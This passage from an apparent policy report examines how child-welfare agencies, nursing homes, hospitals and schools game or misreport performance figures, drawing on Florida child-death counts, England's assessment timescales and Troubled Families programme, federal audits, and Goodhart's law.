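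Even accurate completion dates would cause this harm, because they would give managers a reason not to look further. Munro used the loop to illustrate how to think about the system and did not test it.

In her final report, *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, Munro (2011) wrote that the prescribed timescales "distort practice" and recommended that the government remove them, along with the division between initial and core assessments. Four councils were already working under exemptions that let them try a more flexible approach. Munro still wanted services to act quickly, but she thought timeliness should apply to the whole process of helping a child, not just the opening stage.

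Ofsted's published guidance told inspectors to consider the quality of an assessment and whether the response suited the child. But social workers believed that inspectors cared most about process, and Munro pointed out that people respond to how they believe others judge them. Senior managers had a further reason to concentrate on deadlines, which were easier to control than the quality of a conversation with a family at home. In 2009, the association of children's services directors complained that Ofsted's inspections themselves were process-driven and that councils were in danger of managing for the inspection instead of for children.

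Munro's evidence was broad but mostly testimony. Her first report drew on more than 450 submissions, and a later survey brought about 550 responses, largely from people who worked in the system and disliked the deadlines. Her review was also not independent of the ethnographic research, since White sat on her reference group and the first report quotes *Performing 'initial assessment'* (Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues, 2010), which came from the same project. Her agreement with White's group is therefore weaker evidence than if she had reached the same view separately.

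The best reply to Munro is that the deadlines addressed a real problem. She conceded that there was "no golden age" and that each reform had followed the discovery of serious defects. Before the deadlines, a social worker could leave a case untouched for weeks, and the family had no rule to cite. Even a crude deadline can get a child seen, and the rise in punctuality up to 2007 must include some children who got a visit sooner. None of these studies measured how much those children benefited.

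Delay was one of the failings in the Climbié case that the deadlines were supposed to correct. The inquiry also criticised staff for assuming that anonymous calls were malicious, and a family friend who wanted to stay anonymous had referred Victoria twice. Several years later, White's group found busy teams making the same assumption, partly because the deadline gave them a reason to keep cases out.

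The evidence supports a position between the two. A time limit on the first visit to a child is easy to defend because a late visit can cause irreversible harm, but a limit on finishing a ten-page form is much harder to defend because staff can meet it without learning anything about the child. The English system tied the two together and mostly measured whether staff finished the form on time.

### What England counts in 2026

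The government took only part of Munro's advice. In 2013 it merged the two assessments but kept a time limit of 45 working days, which still applies. Hood and colleagues called the move "half-hearted". The national *Children in need census 2026 to 2027 guide* still includes each assessment's start date in the data requested from councils, and some councils' own monthly summaries still show the share they finish within 45 days. The re-referral rate is also still in use. In the year to March 2024, 139,080 of 621,880 referrals, or 22 percent, were repeats within a year, about the same proportion as in the early 2000s.

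The government publishes its newest set of national indicators on a dashboard it launched in 2024. The Department for Education's *Children's Social Care Dashboard* (2026) groups them under four outcomes: families stay together and get help, children are safe inside and outside the home, relatives and friends support them, and those in care have stable, loving homes. Three further headings cover cooperation between agencies, leadership and the workforce. The indicators include repeat referrals within a year and social worker turnover.

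The department says the dashboard is "not intended to be a tool to measure local authority performance" and that it will not prompt an inspection. It wants councils to use the figures to learn from each other. This is close to what Munro asked for, and it removes one reason to game the figures. But the dashboard is public, so anybody can compare one council with its neighbors, and Ofsted, which inspects separately, can draw on a range of its own data. By Munro's argument, the effect depends on whether directors believe the department's assurance.

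The dashboard also uses data that the councils already supply. It does not yet measure how children and families experienced the service, which the department lists as one of the gaps it plans to fill.

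## How have child-welfare agencies made their outcomes look better?

Meeting deadlines doesn't show whether a child is safe, so the natural remedy is to judge agencies by what happens to children and families. Measures include how many children died or were harmed again, how many are in care, and how many families got the help they needed. Staff can't improve these figures by skipping pages of a form, but the agency being judged usually decides whether neglect caused a death, whether a child counts as being in care, and when a family has recovered.

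### Counting child deaths in Florida

In most of Florida, the state's Department of Children and Families investigates child deaths and marks a death "verified" if it concludes that abuse or neglect was the cause. For years, the standard measure of the department was the number of verified deaths in families it already knew. *Preserving Families But Losing Children*, the main story in the Miami Herald's 2014 series "Innocents Lost", counted at least 477 such deaths over about six years, far more than the department had reported to the governor and legislature.

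That autumn the governor, Rick Scott, who was running for re-election, told voters that these deaths had fallen from 97 in 2009 to 36 in 2013. The Miami Herald's *Despite reforms, child deaths still uncounted in Florida* put the 2013 figure at 72. The newspaper had counted 107 for 2009, according to a critique of its series, the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform's *Innocents Lost to Shoddy Journalism* (2014). The two counts were close for 2009, but the newspaper's was twice the governor's for 2013. The governor's count fell by 63 percent over those four years, and the newspaper's fell by 33 percent.

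Part of the gap comes from how DCF defined neglect. In September 2010, DCF issued guidelines telling investigators to verify a drowning as neglect only if the caregiver understood the risk and "with intent, allowed the child to be placed at risk". Over Memorial Day weekend in 2011, a one-year-old boy drowned at a community pool while his mother sat some way off, texting. The department did not verify the death as neglect, reasoning that other parents at the pool had supervised their children no better. Investigators verified 58 of 76 drownings as neglect in 2009, and nine of 66 in 2014 up to mid-October.

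The department's own website shows how much depended on the label:

| Year | Child deaths reported | Verified as abuse or neglect | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 474 | 206 | 43% |
| 2010 | 469 | 164 | 35% |
| 2011 | 428 | 136 | 32% |
| 2012 | 408 | 129 | 32% |
| 2013 | 432 | 45 | 10% |

If investigators had verified the same share of deaths in 2013 as in 2009, they would have counted about 188. About 18 of the drop of 161 therefore came from a fall in the number of deaths, and the other 143 came from investigators verifying a smaller share of them.

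The new definition can't explain the whole drop, though. Drownings and deaths from unsafe sleep, the two kinds the guidelines dealt with, made up 89 of the verified deaths in 2009. Unsafe sleep alone made up 26 in 2013, so the two categories together can account for at most 63 of the drop. The steepest fall also came between 2012 and 2013, more than two years after the guidelines.

Slow investigations probably explain much of the rest. As late as October 2014, DCF had not verified any of the 39 deaths from 2013 on its Miami-Dade County list, and 15 were still under investigation. One of the 39 was a boy whose mother's boyfriend was in jail awaiting trial for murdering him. DCF changed that case to "verified" on the day the Miami Herald asked about it. The newspaper also found cases in which DCF had verified a death and later reversed its finding. In one, a three-week-old girl had died in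 bed with her parents, who had smoked marijuana that night. The final review still attributed the death to the parents' "extensive use of drugs", but DCF no longer counted it as verified.

In Broward County, the sheriff's office investigated child deaths under contract and insisted on counting drownings and accidental suffocations. It verified 21 of 30 deaths in 2013, or 70 percent. If the statewide totals include Broward's, the rest of Florida verified 24 of 402, or 6 percent. Neglect is unlikely to have been ten times as common in Broward, so the two sets of investigators must have applied different standards, though the figures don't show which was right.

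### The critics' reply

The coalition, an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removal of children from their families, argued that the Herald had left out an earlier change in how neglect was defined. It said that a state committee that reviews child deaths began pressing officials in 2006 to label every drowning as neglect, that this produced the rise the Herald reported, and that the 2010 guidelines only brought the definition back to a middle position.

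The committee also had a reason to want a wide definition, because state law let it review a death only if officials had classified the cause as abuse or neglect. Each additional death classified that way gave it another case to learn from. If the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform is right, the 2009 figure was too high and the 2013 figure too low for similar reasons.

The coalition's reply is persuasive about trends. The 2009 and 2013 figures use different definitions, so comparing them doesn't justify praising or blaming the governor. The reply is less persuasive as a defence of the department's numbers. A return to a middle definition would not explain why Miami-Dade had no verified deaths out of 39, and the coalition concedes that Florida may undercount. The coalition also says that deaths had already declined in 2009, although the Herald passage it quotes puts the peak in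 that year.

The coalition's better objection is to the Herald's blaming the deaths on a policy of keeping families together. The newspaper counted deaths only from 2008 onwards and did not search earlier years in the same way, when the state removed far more children. It also looked only at families in which a child had died, which the coalition compared to judging the safety of air travel from crash investigations.

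Counting all child deaths leaves much less room for interpretation than counting neglect deaths. A law passed after the series requires DCF to list every reported child death on its website, so outsiders can now see that the verified share fell sharply while the total barely changed.

### Thirty deaths with no incident reports

DCF rules also require staff to file an incident report within one working day of a child's death. According to the Miami Herald's *How DCF kept 30 child deaths off the books*, a supervisor in the department's Southeast Region emailed an administrator a report in December 2013 on a newborn who had probably suffocated in her mother's bed. The administrator deleted it and told the supervisor to withdraw it, writing, "No incident reports right now on death cases." At the time, reporters were using incident reports to compile their count.

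At the end of March 2014, the newspaper asked for all incident reports since November. As DCF gathered them, a quality-assurance employee checked the region's files against the state's child-abuse hotline and found 30 deaths with no report. A colleague created the missing reports over the next two days. Many were four sentences or shorter and included little or nothing about the family's history with the department. One recorded a baby's death as accidental, although the region's director had already told the deputy secretary that it was probably a homicide.

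Mike Carroll, the head of DCF, called the lapse a mistake and said he had seen no evidence of a conspiracy. Regional managers told him they had stopped filing because they were developing a new reporting tool. That explanation is weak, because an office waiting for a new tool normally keeps using the old one, and the rest of the state had filed about 145 reports in the same period. Still, the email doesn't give a reason, and the deaths remained in the hotline's records, which is why one employee could find all 30 quickly.

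In June 2014 a Miami-Dade grand jury accused DCF administrators of "intentionally and deliberately" manipulating investigations so that few children would appear to be dying, as WFTV, an Orlando television station, reported. The jurors objected to both the new definition and the withheld deaths, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Grand jury accuses Florida agency of undercounting child deaths* (2014). The coalition's argument at least partly answers the objection to the definition, but it does not address the withheld deaths, for which the department suspended a supervisor for two days, according to WUSF, a Florida public broadcaster.

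### Visits that may not have happened

Most of what an agency knows about a living child comes from a caseworker's notes, and a caseworker can record a visit that never happened. The Indiana Office of Inspector General (2023) found credible evidence that a former child-welfare worker had falsified records in at least nine cases, and the county prosecutor charged the worker with official misconduct.

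The allegations in Florida are wider and less certain. On 27 August 2026, a grand jury covering Marion, Lake and Sumter counties issued a report meant to "sound an alarm" (WFTV, *Marion Grand Jury report claims Florida DCF is "failing catastrophically"*, 2026). It cites 12 cases in which law enforcement accused employees of the Department of Children and Families (DCF) of falsifying records (Fox 35 Orlando, *Central Florida DCF failed to protect children in central Florida, report says*). It also alleges that workers closed cases too early and routinely failed to respond to abuse reports in the evenings and at weekends. DCF had visited one family 14 times before a child died.

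These remain allegations. WFTV's *'Failing Catastrophically'* (2026) notes that the grand jury's findings alone do not establish them and may not reflect DCF's view of the cases. The department did not answer the jurors' questions. Even if all 12 accusations are true, they can't show how common the practice is, because nobody has said how many files the police looked at.

### What federal audits of case files can find

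HHS OIG has been auditing how states respond to reports of child abuse since 2024. For *West Virginia Did Not Comply With Intake, Screening, Assessment, and Investigation Requirements* (2025), its auditors randomly selected 100 of the 23,759 reports that the state accepted for assessment in a year and compared each case file with the state's own rules. They found at least one violation in 91 of the 100, which implies a statewide rate between 85 and 95 percent.

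| Requirement | Files that fell short, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Send parents a letter about the outcome | 74 |
| Finish the assessment within 30 days | 61 |
| Interview every child and adult in the home on time | 41 |
| Tell professionals who reported a concern whether the state accepted it | 41 |
| Make a same-day safety plan for an unsafe child | 9 |
| Use the safety checklist correctly | 8 |

The headline figure counts a missing letter the same as a child nobody saw. Officials said that overloaded staff had put interviews with children ahead of paperwork, which is sensible. But 37 files had interviews between 2 and 523 days late, and four had no record that workers ever held all the required interviews. The last row has the fewest files but is perhaps the most alarming. In six files, a worker had ticked at least one sign of danger, which makes a child unsafe under state policy, but the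 software still let the worker conclude that the child was safe. Officials agreed that three of those conclusions were wrong. Three in 100 would mean about 700 families across the state, though the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 150 to 2,000.

The auditors did not report falsification, but their method could hardly have detected it. They read files and interviewed state officials, and they don't mention contacting families. An invented visit would pass if the caseworker dated it correctly, while a real visit that the caseworker forgot to record would fail. The nursing-home auditors could check the home's account against hospital bills, but here the same caseworker supplies both the claim and the evidence for it.

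Audit results vary widely between states. HHS OIG's *Maine Did Not Comply With Screening, Assessment, and Investigation Requirements* estimated that 94 percent of reports had at least one breach. In Arkansas the figure was 138 of 140 sampled reports, and in Iowa 35 of 100, according to the blog Bureaucracy Times' *Thirty-Five Percent Is the Good News From Iowa's Child Protection Audit* (2026). Iowa looks far better, but 27 of its 35 failures involved letters to parents. According to the blog, the audit also gives no results for some of the most important rules, such as how soon a worker must see the child, so Iowa may have done better or may just have been tested on fewer rules.

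HHS OIG chose West Virginia for an audit partly because of news coverage and partly by comparing states on measures that included child deaths and repeat maltreatment. States supply much of the data for both measures. A state that labels most drownings as accidents will look safer on child deaths and so be less likely to attract an audit.

Agencies don't always fix the problems that audits find. In Illinois, state auditors asked for the required home safety checklists in a sample of 50 cases, and the child-welfare department could not produce 82 percent of them, according to a legislator cited in Stapleton's *Rep on DCFS audit* (2026). The auditors had already made all six of their recommendations in 2022, according to CBS News' *All 6 recommendations in new DCFS audit were also made in 2022*.

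### When one federal measure works against another

An agency can report every case accurately and still get a misleading score. In a 2004 paper, *Unintended Consequences of the Push for Accountability*, the child-welfare researchers Mark Courtney, Barbara Needell and Fred Wulczyn argued that the national standards in US federal reviews of state agencies were badly designed. Several early standards covered only the children who left foster care in a given year. One required that at least 32 percent of the children who left for adoption had done so within 24 months of entering care.

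Suppose a state completes 100 adoptions in a year, 35 of them within 24 months, and passes the standard at 35 percent. The next year it matches those numbers and also finds parents for 40 children who have waited five years. Now 35 of 140 adoptions are quick, and the state fails at 25 percent, although no child is worse off and 40 more have a family. A manager who cared only about the standard would have left those 40 children in care, because the calculation excludes children who remain there.

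The standard on returns to care had a similar flaw, because a state could fail it by keeping more children out of care. It required that no more than 8.6 percent of children entering care in a year had left it within the previous twelve months. If 1,000 children enter and 80 of them are returning, the rate is 8 percent and the state passes. If the state then helps families so that 200 of the other children never enter care, the same 80 are 10 percent of the 800 who enter, and the state fails.

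The measures also conflict with each other. Another standard rewarded states for returning children to their parents within twelve months. A state can meet it by sending children home before the parents are ready, but some of those children will come back into care. It can reduce the number who come back by keeping children in care longer than they need. If a child's mother is nine months into drug treatment, the right date to go home depends on how she is doing, but either standard alone gives the agency a reason to choose the date that improves its own results.

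The Children's Bureau accepted part of this criticism. For the third round of reviews, which began in 2015, it followed all children who entered care in a given period, including those who stayed, and used returns to care as a check on states trying to speed up departures. This removes the adoption problem in the example above, but prevention still affects the results. When a state keeps easier cases out of foster care, the children who still enter have harder problems and take longer to leave.

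Pressure over child deaths can distort other measures too. In the first full month after the Herald's series, the number of children Florida removed from their families rose by 40 percent, according to the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform. Some of those removals may have saved a child, but others probably took children from homes that were safe enough, a harm that death counts don't measure.

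### Children who never enter the count

The simplest way to improve every foster-care measure at once is to move children out of their homes without placing them in foster care. A caseworker who is worried about two children can ask a court to place them in the state's custody, or she can tell their mother that she will go to court unless the children move in with their grandmother. If the mother agrees, the children leave home that evening, just as they would under a court order. But because the state has no legal custody, they don't appear in the federal count of children in care, so they can't be counted as waiting too long for a permanent home or returning to care within a year.

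The law professor Josh Gupta-Kagan called this "hidden foster care" in a 2020 article, *America's Hidden Foster Care System*, and estimated that it happens tens or even hundreds of thousands of times a year. The range is wide because agencies generally don't report the cases, which is part of his argument.

There is a good argument for the practice, since most children would rather stay with a grandmother than with strangers, and many families prefer to keep courts out of their lives. But without a court case, no judge checks whether the children needed to leave, the mother usually has no lawyer, and the grandmother often gets none of the money that a foster parent would. Agencies could have adopted the practice without meaning to game their statistics, because it is quicker and cheaper than going to court, but it improves the statistics either way.

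It also makes a falling number of children in care hard to interpret. In Florida the number fell from 30,200 in 2003 to 18,185 in early 2014. The number of children whom the state supervised at home or whose families got services also fell, from 17,300 to 12,132. The Miami Herald took this as a sign that the state was leaving children in danger without help. The coalition cites independent evaluations of Florida's reforms that found reducing removals did not make children less safe. Neither set of figures shows how many children were living with relatives at a caseworker's request.

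### Troubled Families

England's Troubled Families programme was perhaps the clearest test of paying for reported outcomes. After riots in several cities in August 2011, the government set out to "turn around" the lives of 120,000 families with problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment. The programme started in 2012 and paid councils up to £4,000 per family, part at the start and the rest when they reported success. By May 2015, councils had reported turning around 116,654 of about 118,000 families, or 99 percent.

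A family counted as turned around if, over three school terms, each child had fewer than three temporary exclusions and missed less than 15 percent of school without permission, and if the family's antisocial behaviour and youth offending had fallen by set amounts. It was also enough for one adult to move from out-of-work benefits to a steady job. A family could therefore count while the father was still violent or the rent unpaid. Like Haringey's count of caseloads in families, the number of families turned around could be accurate by its own definition and still mislead people who took "turned around" literally.

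Families also improve without help, especially if officials pick them at a bad moment. Suppose that in any given year a family has a 60 percent chance of meeting the criteria with no help, and that a council can claim at any point in three years. Only about 6 percent of families (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) would never meet the criteria, so the council could truthfully report a 94 percent success rate for doing nothing. This calculation overstates the rate, because a family that does badly one year is more likely to do badly the next, but it shows why a 99 percent success rate was weak evidence that the programme worked. Critics also reported that some councils had claimed for families they found by searching their own records and had never worked with.

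The government's evaluators compared families in the programme with similar families outside it, using national records on schooling, benefits, crime and child protection. In October 2016 they reported no consistent evidence of any significant or systematic effect. In a separate survey, however, families in the programme were more confident about the future and more likely to say they were managing financially. The evaluators warned that the data were patchy and that they had followed families for only about a year, so they could have missed modest or slow benefits. But an effect close to the one the councils had reported would have been very hard to miss. In December 2016 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the phrase "turned around" as misleading.

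The later evidence is better for the programme. A second phase, from 2015, took in up to 400,000 families and asked councils to show "significant and sustained" progress against broader plans. A 2019 evaluation again used matched families and found that, about two years after joining, 1.7 percent of children in the programme were in care, compared with 2.5 percent in the comparison group. Fewer adults and teenagers in the programme had received custodial sentences. Matching can't rule out that the families who joined differed in ways the records missed, but the difference in care is large and concerns an outcome that matters to children.

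The work with families may well have helped in the first phase too, with effects too small or slow for the first evaluators to find. Nobody could have determined from the councils' claims whether the work helped in either phase, because the claims counted the families that met the criteria but included no estimate of how many would have met them anyway.

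## Does it matter that the people served cannot contradict the numbers?

A woman with advanced dementia cannot write to the inspectors, and a baby cannot tell anyone that the social worker never came. This probably lets whoever reports on them get away with more when a harm has no outward sign, such as pain. But the data on serious falls don't fit this pattern well, because nursing homes leave out a smaller share of their oldest residents' falls than of their youngest residents'. English hospitals and Chicago schools also gamed their figures, although patients and parents were free to complain.

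### When does it pay to leave out a harm?

Suppose a provider gains B by leaving a harm out of its report and pays F if somebody exposes the omission. If p is the chance of exposure, the omission pays when

B > pF

Let c be the chance that the harmed person or her family exposes the omission, and a the chance that an independent record does, for example because an auditor compares the report with a hospital's bill. The omission stays hidden only if both fail, so

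p = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − a)

Suppose a provider gains B = 1 from an omission and is penalized F = 5 if it is caught. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. The provider no longer benefits from omission once the probability of being caught, p, reaches 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. If families expose one omission in four (c = 0.25), the expected penalty is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, which exceeds the gain, so the provider reports honestly without any audit. If nobody will ever speak up (c = 0), audits must catch at least one omission in five.

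| Chance that the family exposes it (c) | Audit chance needed if B = 1 | Audit chance needed if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The last column matters because the gain from a low fall rate is about to grow. HHS OIG notes that CMS will start basing bonus payments to nursing homes on fall rates in 2027. If the gain doubles and the penalty stays the same, families who speak up a quarter of the time are no longer enough on their own to keep the provider honest.

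In this model, the silence of the people served matters most when there are no audits. A family that exposes one omission in four raises the chance of exposure by 25 percentage points if there are no audits, but by only 12.5 points if audits already catch half of omissions. If the penalty is smaller than the gain from an omission, there is a net gain even when exposure is certain.

The formula treats exposure by the family and exposure by an audit as independent. If audits caught only omissions that families would have exposed anyway, a c of 0.25 and an a of 0.2 would give a combined chance of exposure of 0.25 instead of 0.4. The model also covers only providers who weigh B against pF and decide to leave something out, whereas much of the under-reporting of falls looks like carelessness.

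### Neglect without a false report

A provider can also neglect people while reporting everything truthfully. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers often pay fixed wages even where they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Their answer was that most jobs contain several tasks, and a bonus for one draws attention away from the rest. In their starkest case, a worker will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides it between two tasks. Her employer needs both done but can measure only one. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task moves all her effort to it, so the employer does better to pay no bonus.

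Complaints are a rough measure of the tasks that no form covers. If a resident can tell her daughter that nobody helped her to the toilet all morning, a manager who moves staff from that work to tasks that count toward the star rating will probably hear about it. If she can't, the manager sees only the better score. Residents' inability to complain may therefore do more damage to unmeasured care than to the accuracy of reports. The data on falls can't test this, because the form covers falls.

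### Four ways a score can fail

Objections from the people served would help with only some of the mechanisms that Goodhart's law covers. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both use their list.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example from care |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is an imperfect guide, so the top scorers are partly lucky | A home publishes a fall rate of zero because chance kept its two falls off the form |
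| Extremal | The link between score and goal breaks down at extreme values | Fewer falls usually means better care, but a home can get to zero by keeping everyone in a chair |
| Causal | Score and goal rise together for some other reason, so pushing up the score does nothing for the goal | Well-run councils finish assessments on time, but hurrying the forms doesn't make a council well run |
| Adversarial | Somebody manipulates the score | Nurses add a false schizophrenia diagnosis |

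The exposure model applies to the adversarial type. Objections could also help with the extremal type, since a resident who spends all day in a chair would complain if she could. There may be a real trade-off in that case, as Sanghavi and Chen suggest that homes that avoid restraints and help residents move about could have more falls and fewer pressure ulcers. In the regressional and causal cases nobody has lied, and even a resident with a perfect memory could not detect the problem from her own experience.

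How much harm a bad score does depends on how large the gap between score and truth can become. The usual notation is

M = G + ξ

where M is the measured score, G is true quality and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the gap. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works out what happens among the very highest scores. If the gap follows a bell curve, the damage is slight. If both follow power laws, and huge gaps are more common than outstanding quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top scorers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong regime, in which choosing more strictly by score does active harm. In the weak regime, stricter choice merely becomes useless.

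For an invented example, let true quality across nursing homes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of every 100 homes, 98 report truthfully and two add 3 points to their score. A family accepts only homes above some cut-off:

| Lowest score accepted | Share of accepted homes that inflated | Average true quality of accepted homes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.36 |
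| 2 | 43% | 1.48 |
| 3 | 88% | 1.09 |

Raising the cut-off from 2 to 3 leaves the family with worse homes, because hardly any home reaches 3 honestly. With a cut-off of 4, the average rises again to 1.55, because no home adds more than 3 points. A power law would not limit the points added in this way.

When the people served can object, they limit how far an organization can falsify its figures. A nursing home can leave out one fall without anybody noticing, but it can hardly claim that nobody fell all year if residents and their families talk to each other. Where people can't object, a large lie may be as safe as a small one. Their inability to object could therefore matter for the worst cases of misreporting even if it makes little difference to the average.

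### Whose falls do homes leave out?

If silence protected omissions, homes should leave out the most falls among the people least able to speak. Dementia becomes much more common with age, so the oldest residents should do worst. HHS OIG found the opposite:

| Residents | Serious falls that homes left out |
|---|---|
| Under 65 | 55% |
| 65 to 74 | 51% |
| 75 to 84 | 44% |
| 85 and over | 38% |
| Men | 48% |
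| Women | 41% |
| Medicare only | 53% |
| Medicare and Medicaid | 37% |

Age is a crude proxy for whether residents can speak for themselves. Residents under 65 qualify for Medicare through disability or kidney failure, and some of them can't speak for themselves either. They also make up only 5 percent of the residents who fell.

Length of stay is the obvious confounder, since homes leave out 54 percent of short-stay falls and 27 percent of long-stay ones. If nothing else mattered, every group's omission rate would fall between those two figures, depending on its share of short-stay falls. The oldest group's rate of 38 percent would mean that 41 percent of their falls were short-stay, which is plausible. The youngest group's rate of 55 percent is above the range, so length of stay can't be the whole explanation.

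Sanghavi and colleagues, who modeled short and long stays separately on older data, also found that reporting varied with age when injuries and general health were held constant. The chance that a home reported a fall rose by roughly 7 percentage points between the ages of 65 and 85 for short stays, and by 5 for long ones. The difference between men and women shrank to between 1 and 2 points, so most of the 7-point gap in the federal figures probably comes from something other than sex.

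The Medicaid row also fits poorly with the silence argument. Homes reported falls more fully for residents with Medicaid, who have little money and might be expected to have less influence over a home than those who can afford to leave. Length of stay again explains part of this, but in the Chicago models residents with Medicaid were still 5 to 6 points more likely to have their falls reported than others in the same home.

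The figures by race seem at first to fit the argument better. Homes left out 41 percent of white residents' serious falls and 54 percent of other residents'. Within the same home, staff were about 4 percentage points less likely to report a Black resident's fall than a white resident's. The difference between homes was larger. Among otherwise similar residents, a fall was an estimated 13 to 15 points less likely to be reported in a home where half the residents were Black than in a home with no Black residents. Families may find it harder to get a fall recorded when staff take them less seriously.

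But the pattern reverses for pressure ulcers. Black residents made up 20 percent of residents in the homes that reported ulcers most fully and 16.5 percent in those that reported them least. If falls went unreported because residents were less able to object, ulcers should have gone unreported too. Sanghavi and Chen offer a better explanation, that staff may be better at recording the harm they see most often. In homes with a similar racial mix, white residents had more than twice as many serious falls as Black residents, and Black residents had about twice as many severe ulcers. Homes also tended to report a condition more accurately where it sent more residents to hospital.

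Records of falls before admission also suggest that reporting depends more on what staff know than on fear of exposure. These falls don't reflect on the home, so it has no reason to hide them. Yet homes recorded 94 percent of the serious falls from the month before admission and only about 41 percent of those from two to six months before. Staff are supposed to ask the family and check the medical records. A recent fall is probably in the hospital papers that arrive with the patient, while an older one may depend on somebody remembering to mention it, so the resident's account matters here as a source of information.

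### Residents with dementia

Dementia would be a more direct test than age. HHS OIG reported that 63 percent of the residents who went to hospital after a serious fall were cognitively impaired, but it did not report whether homes left out those residents' falls more often. Sanghavi and Chen report that the share of residents with dementia was 61.3 percent at homes that reported fewer than half of their falls, 62.0 percent in the middle group and 59.5 percent at the most accurate homes. Those shares are nearly the same, but a home's average can't show whose falls its staff left out.

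*Characteristics of Inpatient Falls not Reported in an Incident Reporting System* (Toyabe, 2015) does compare individual patients. Toyabe searched the notes of 4,439 patients admitted to an 825-bed Japanese teaching hospital over three months and found 164 falls, including 41 for which staff had filed no incident report. Only one of the 28 falls by patients with a cognitive disorder went unreported, compared with 40 of the 136 falls by other patients. Staff probably watch confused patients more closely.

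This is weaker evidence against the silence argument than it looks. Staff failed to report 60 percent of unwitnessed falls and 8 percent of witnessed ones. Toyabe notes that patients often don't mention a fall and that staff learn of it by chance in conversation. If a confused patient falls unseen, gets up and can't describe it afterwards, the fall won't appear in the notes, so the study can't count it as unreported. Cognition also dropped out of Toyabe's final model once the model included other factors, such as sex and whether anybody saw the fall.

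Kanten, Mulrow and colleagues (1993), in *Falls*, interviewed 131 long-stay residents of seven nursing homes in San Antonio, Texas, every month for an average of 6.6 months. The residents described 232 falls, while their charts recorded 140 and the homes' incident reports 124. Some residents may have counted a fall twice or misremembered the month, but the gap is wide. The charts and incident reports agreed closely with each other, but this is weak evidence that they were complete, because staff at the same home wrote both.

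How well residents' accounts matched their charts did not depend on their mental status. But the residents in the study were only mildly impaired, so the results can't show what happens when someone cannot answer at all.

Nurses often can't see pain, so it may go unrecorded when residents can't report it. *Multiple imputation to quantify misclassification in observational studies of the cognitively impaired* covers 770,139 nursing-home residents with moderate or severe cognitive impairment. It compares the share recorded as having pain with the share expected if they had no impairment. When residents reported their own pain, the recorded share was 4.5 percentage points below the expected share for moderate impairment and 10.2 points below for severe impairment. When staff assessed the pain, it was 7.2 points below for both groups. The expected share is an estimate, and it would be too high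 if some kinds of dementia reduce pain. But the gaps are what we would expect if impairment kept residents from reporting pain, even if nobody hid anything.

The check against hospital bills can also miss injuries, because a fall enters the data only after somebody has noticed the injury and sent the resident to hospital. If a resident who can't speak has a cracked rib that nobody finds, there is no bill. So the finding that homes report the oldest residents' falls more fully applies only to harms that somebody had already discovered.

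### Patients and pupils who could complain

HHS OIG ran the same check on home health care, which is a fairly close comparison. Many of these patients can phone to complain or have a relative who can, yet agencies did not report 55 percent of their serious falls, about the same share as nursing homes for short-stay patients. But a visiting nurse may see a patient for only a few hours a week and so has less chance to learn of a fall, which could cancel out any advantage of the patient being able to complain.

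English hospital patients could also complain, and most knew roughly how long they had waited. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave each hospital trust an annual rating of zero to three stars (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). Targets for waiting times counted heavily. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood called the system a combination of targets and "an element of terror" and argued that it rested on an assumption that gaming did not matter.

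Reported waits improved, and some of the improvement was real. But in 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 percent of emergency department patients had left within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may remember a wait as longer than it was, but probably not often enough to explain the 19-point gap. At an eye hospital in Bristol, staff met the target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 people lost sight as a result. Holmström and Milgrom described this problem, and it occurred here even though the patients could speak for themselves.

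Researchers disagree about how common such gaming was. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited*, Bevan and Hood found that management by targets always creates gaming. In 2009, Steven Kelman and John Friedman analyzed emergency waiting times at all English hospitals from 2003 to 2006 and found no sign of it. In some of their tests, hospitals with shorter waits had fewer of the problems that gaming should cause. In *Playing the Game of Outcomes-based Performance Management*, Lowe and Wilson (2017) think both bodies of evidence should be taken at face value, since staff in many countries and services describe the same tricks in interviews. They also point out that statistical studies tend to test only one version of each trick. Hospitals' own figures are poorly suited to detecting whether staff started the clock late.

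A patient who had waited five hours knew how long she had waited but not what time the hospital had recorded for her, and one letter of complaint would not have changed the national percentage. The patient survey could be used to challenge the official figure because it asked thousands of patients the same question.

In schools, the people best placed to dispute the numbers may not want to. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for Chicago teachers who had tampered with their pupils' test answers. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for suspicious answer patterns, such as identical runs of answers or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating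 became more common in low-scoring classrooms after the city attached penalties to the scores.

In 2002 the school system used their method to choose classes for a second test under close supervision. Scores in the classes suspected of cheating fell by more than a grade level, while scores in classes that seemed to have improved honestly barely changed.

Although these children could talk and their parents could complain, pupils don't see a teacher correct their answers after they have gone home, and few parents question a good result. English schools show that targets don't always lead to this. Lowe and Wilson cite a study in which education authorities with an exam target improved more than those without one. The study found no sign that they had done so by entering only their stronger pupils, but it could not rule out that teachers had concentrated on pupils just below the pass mark.

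### How much weight silence can bear

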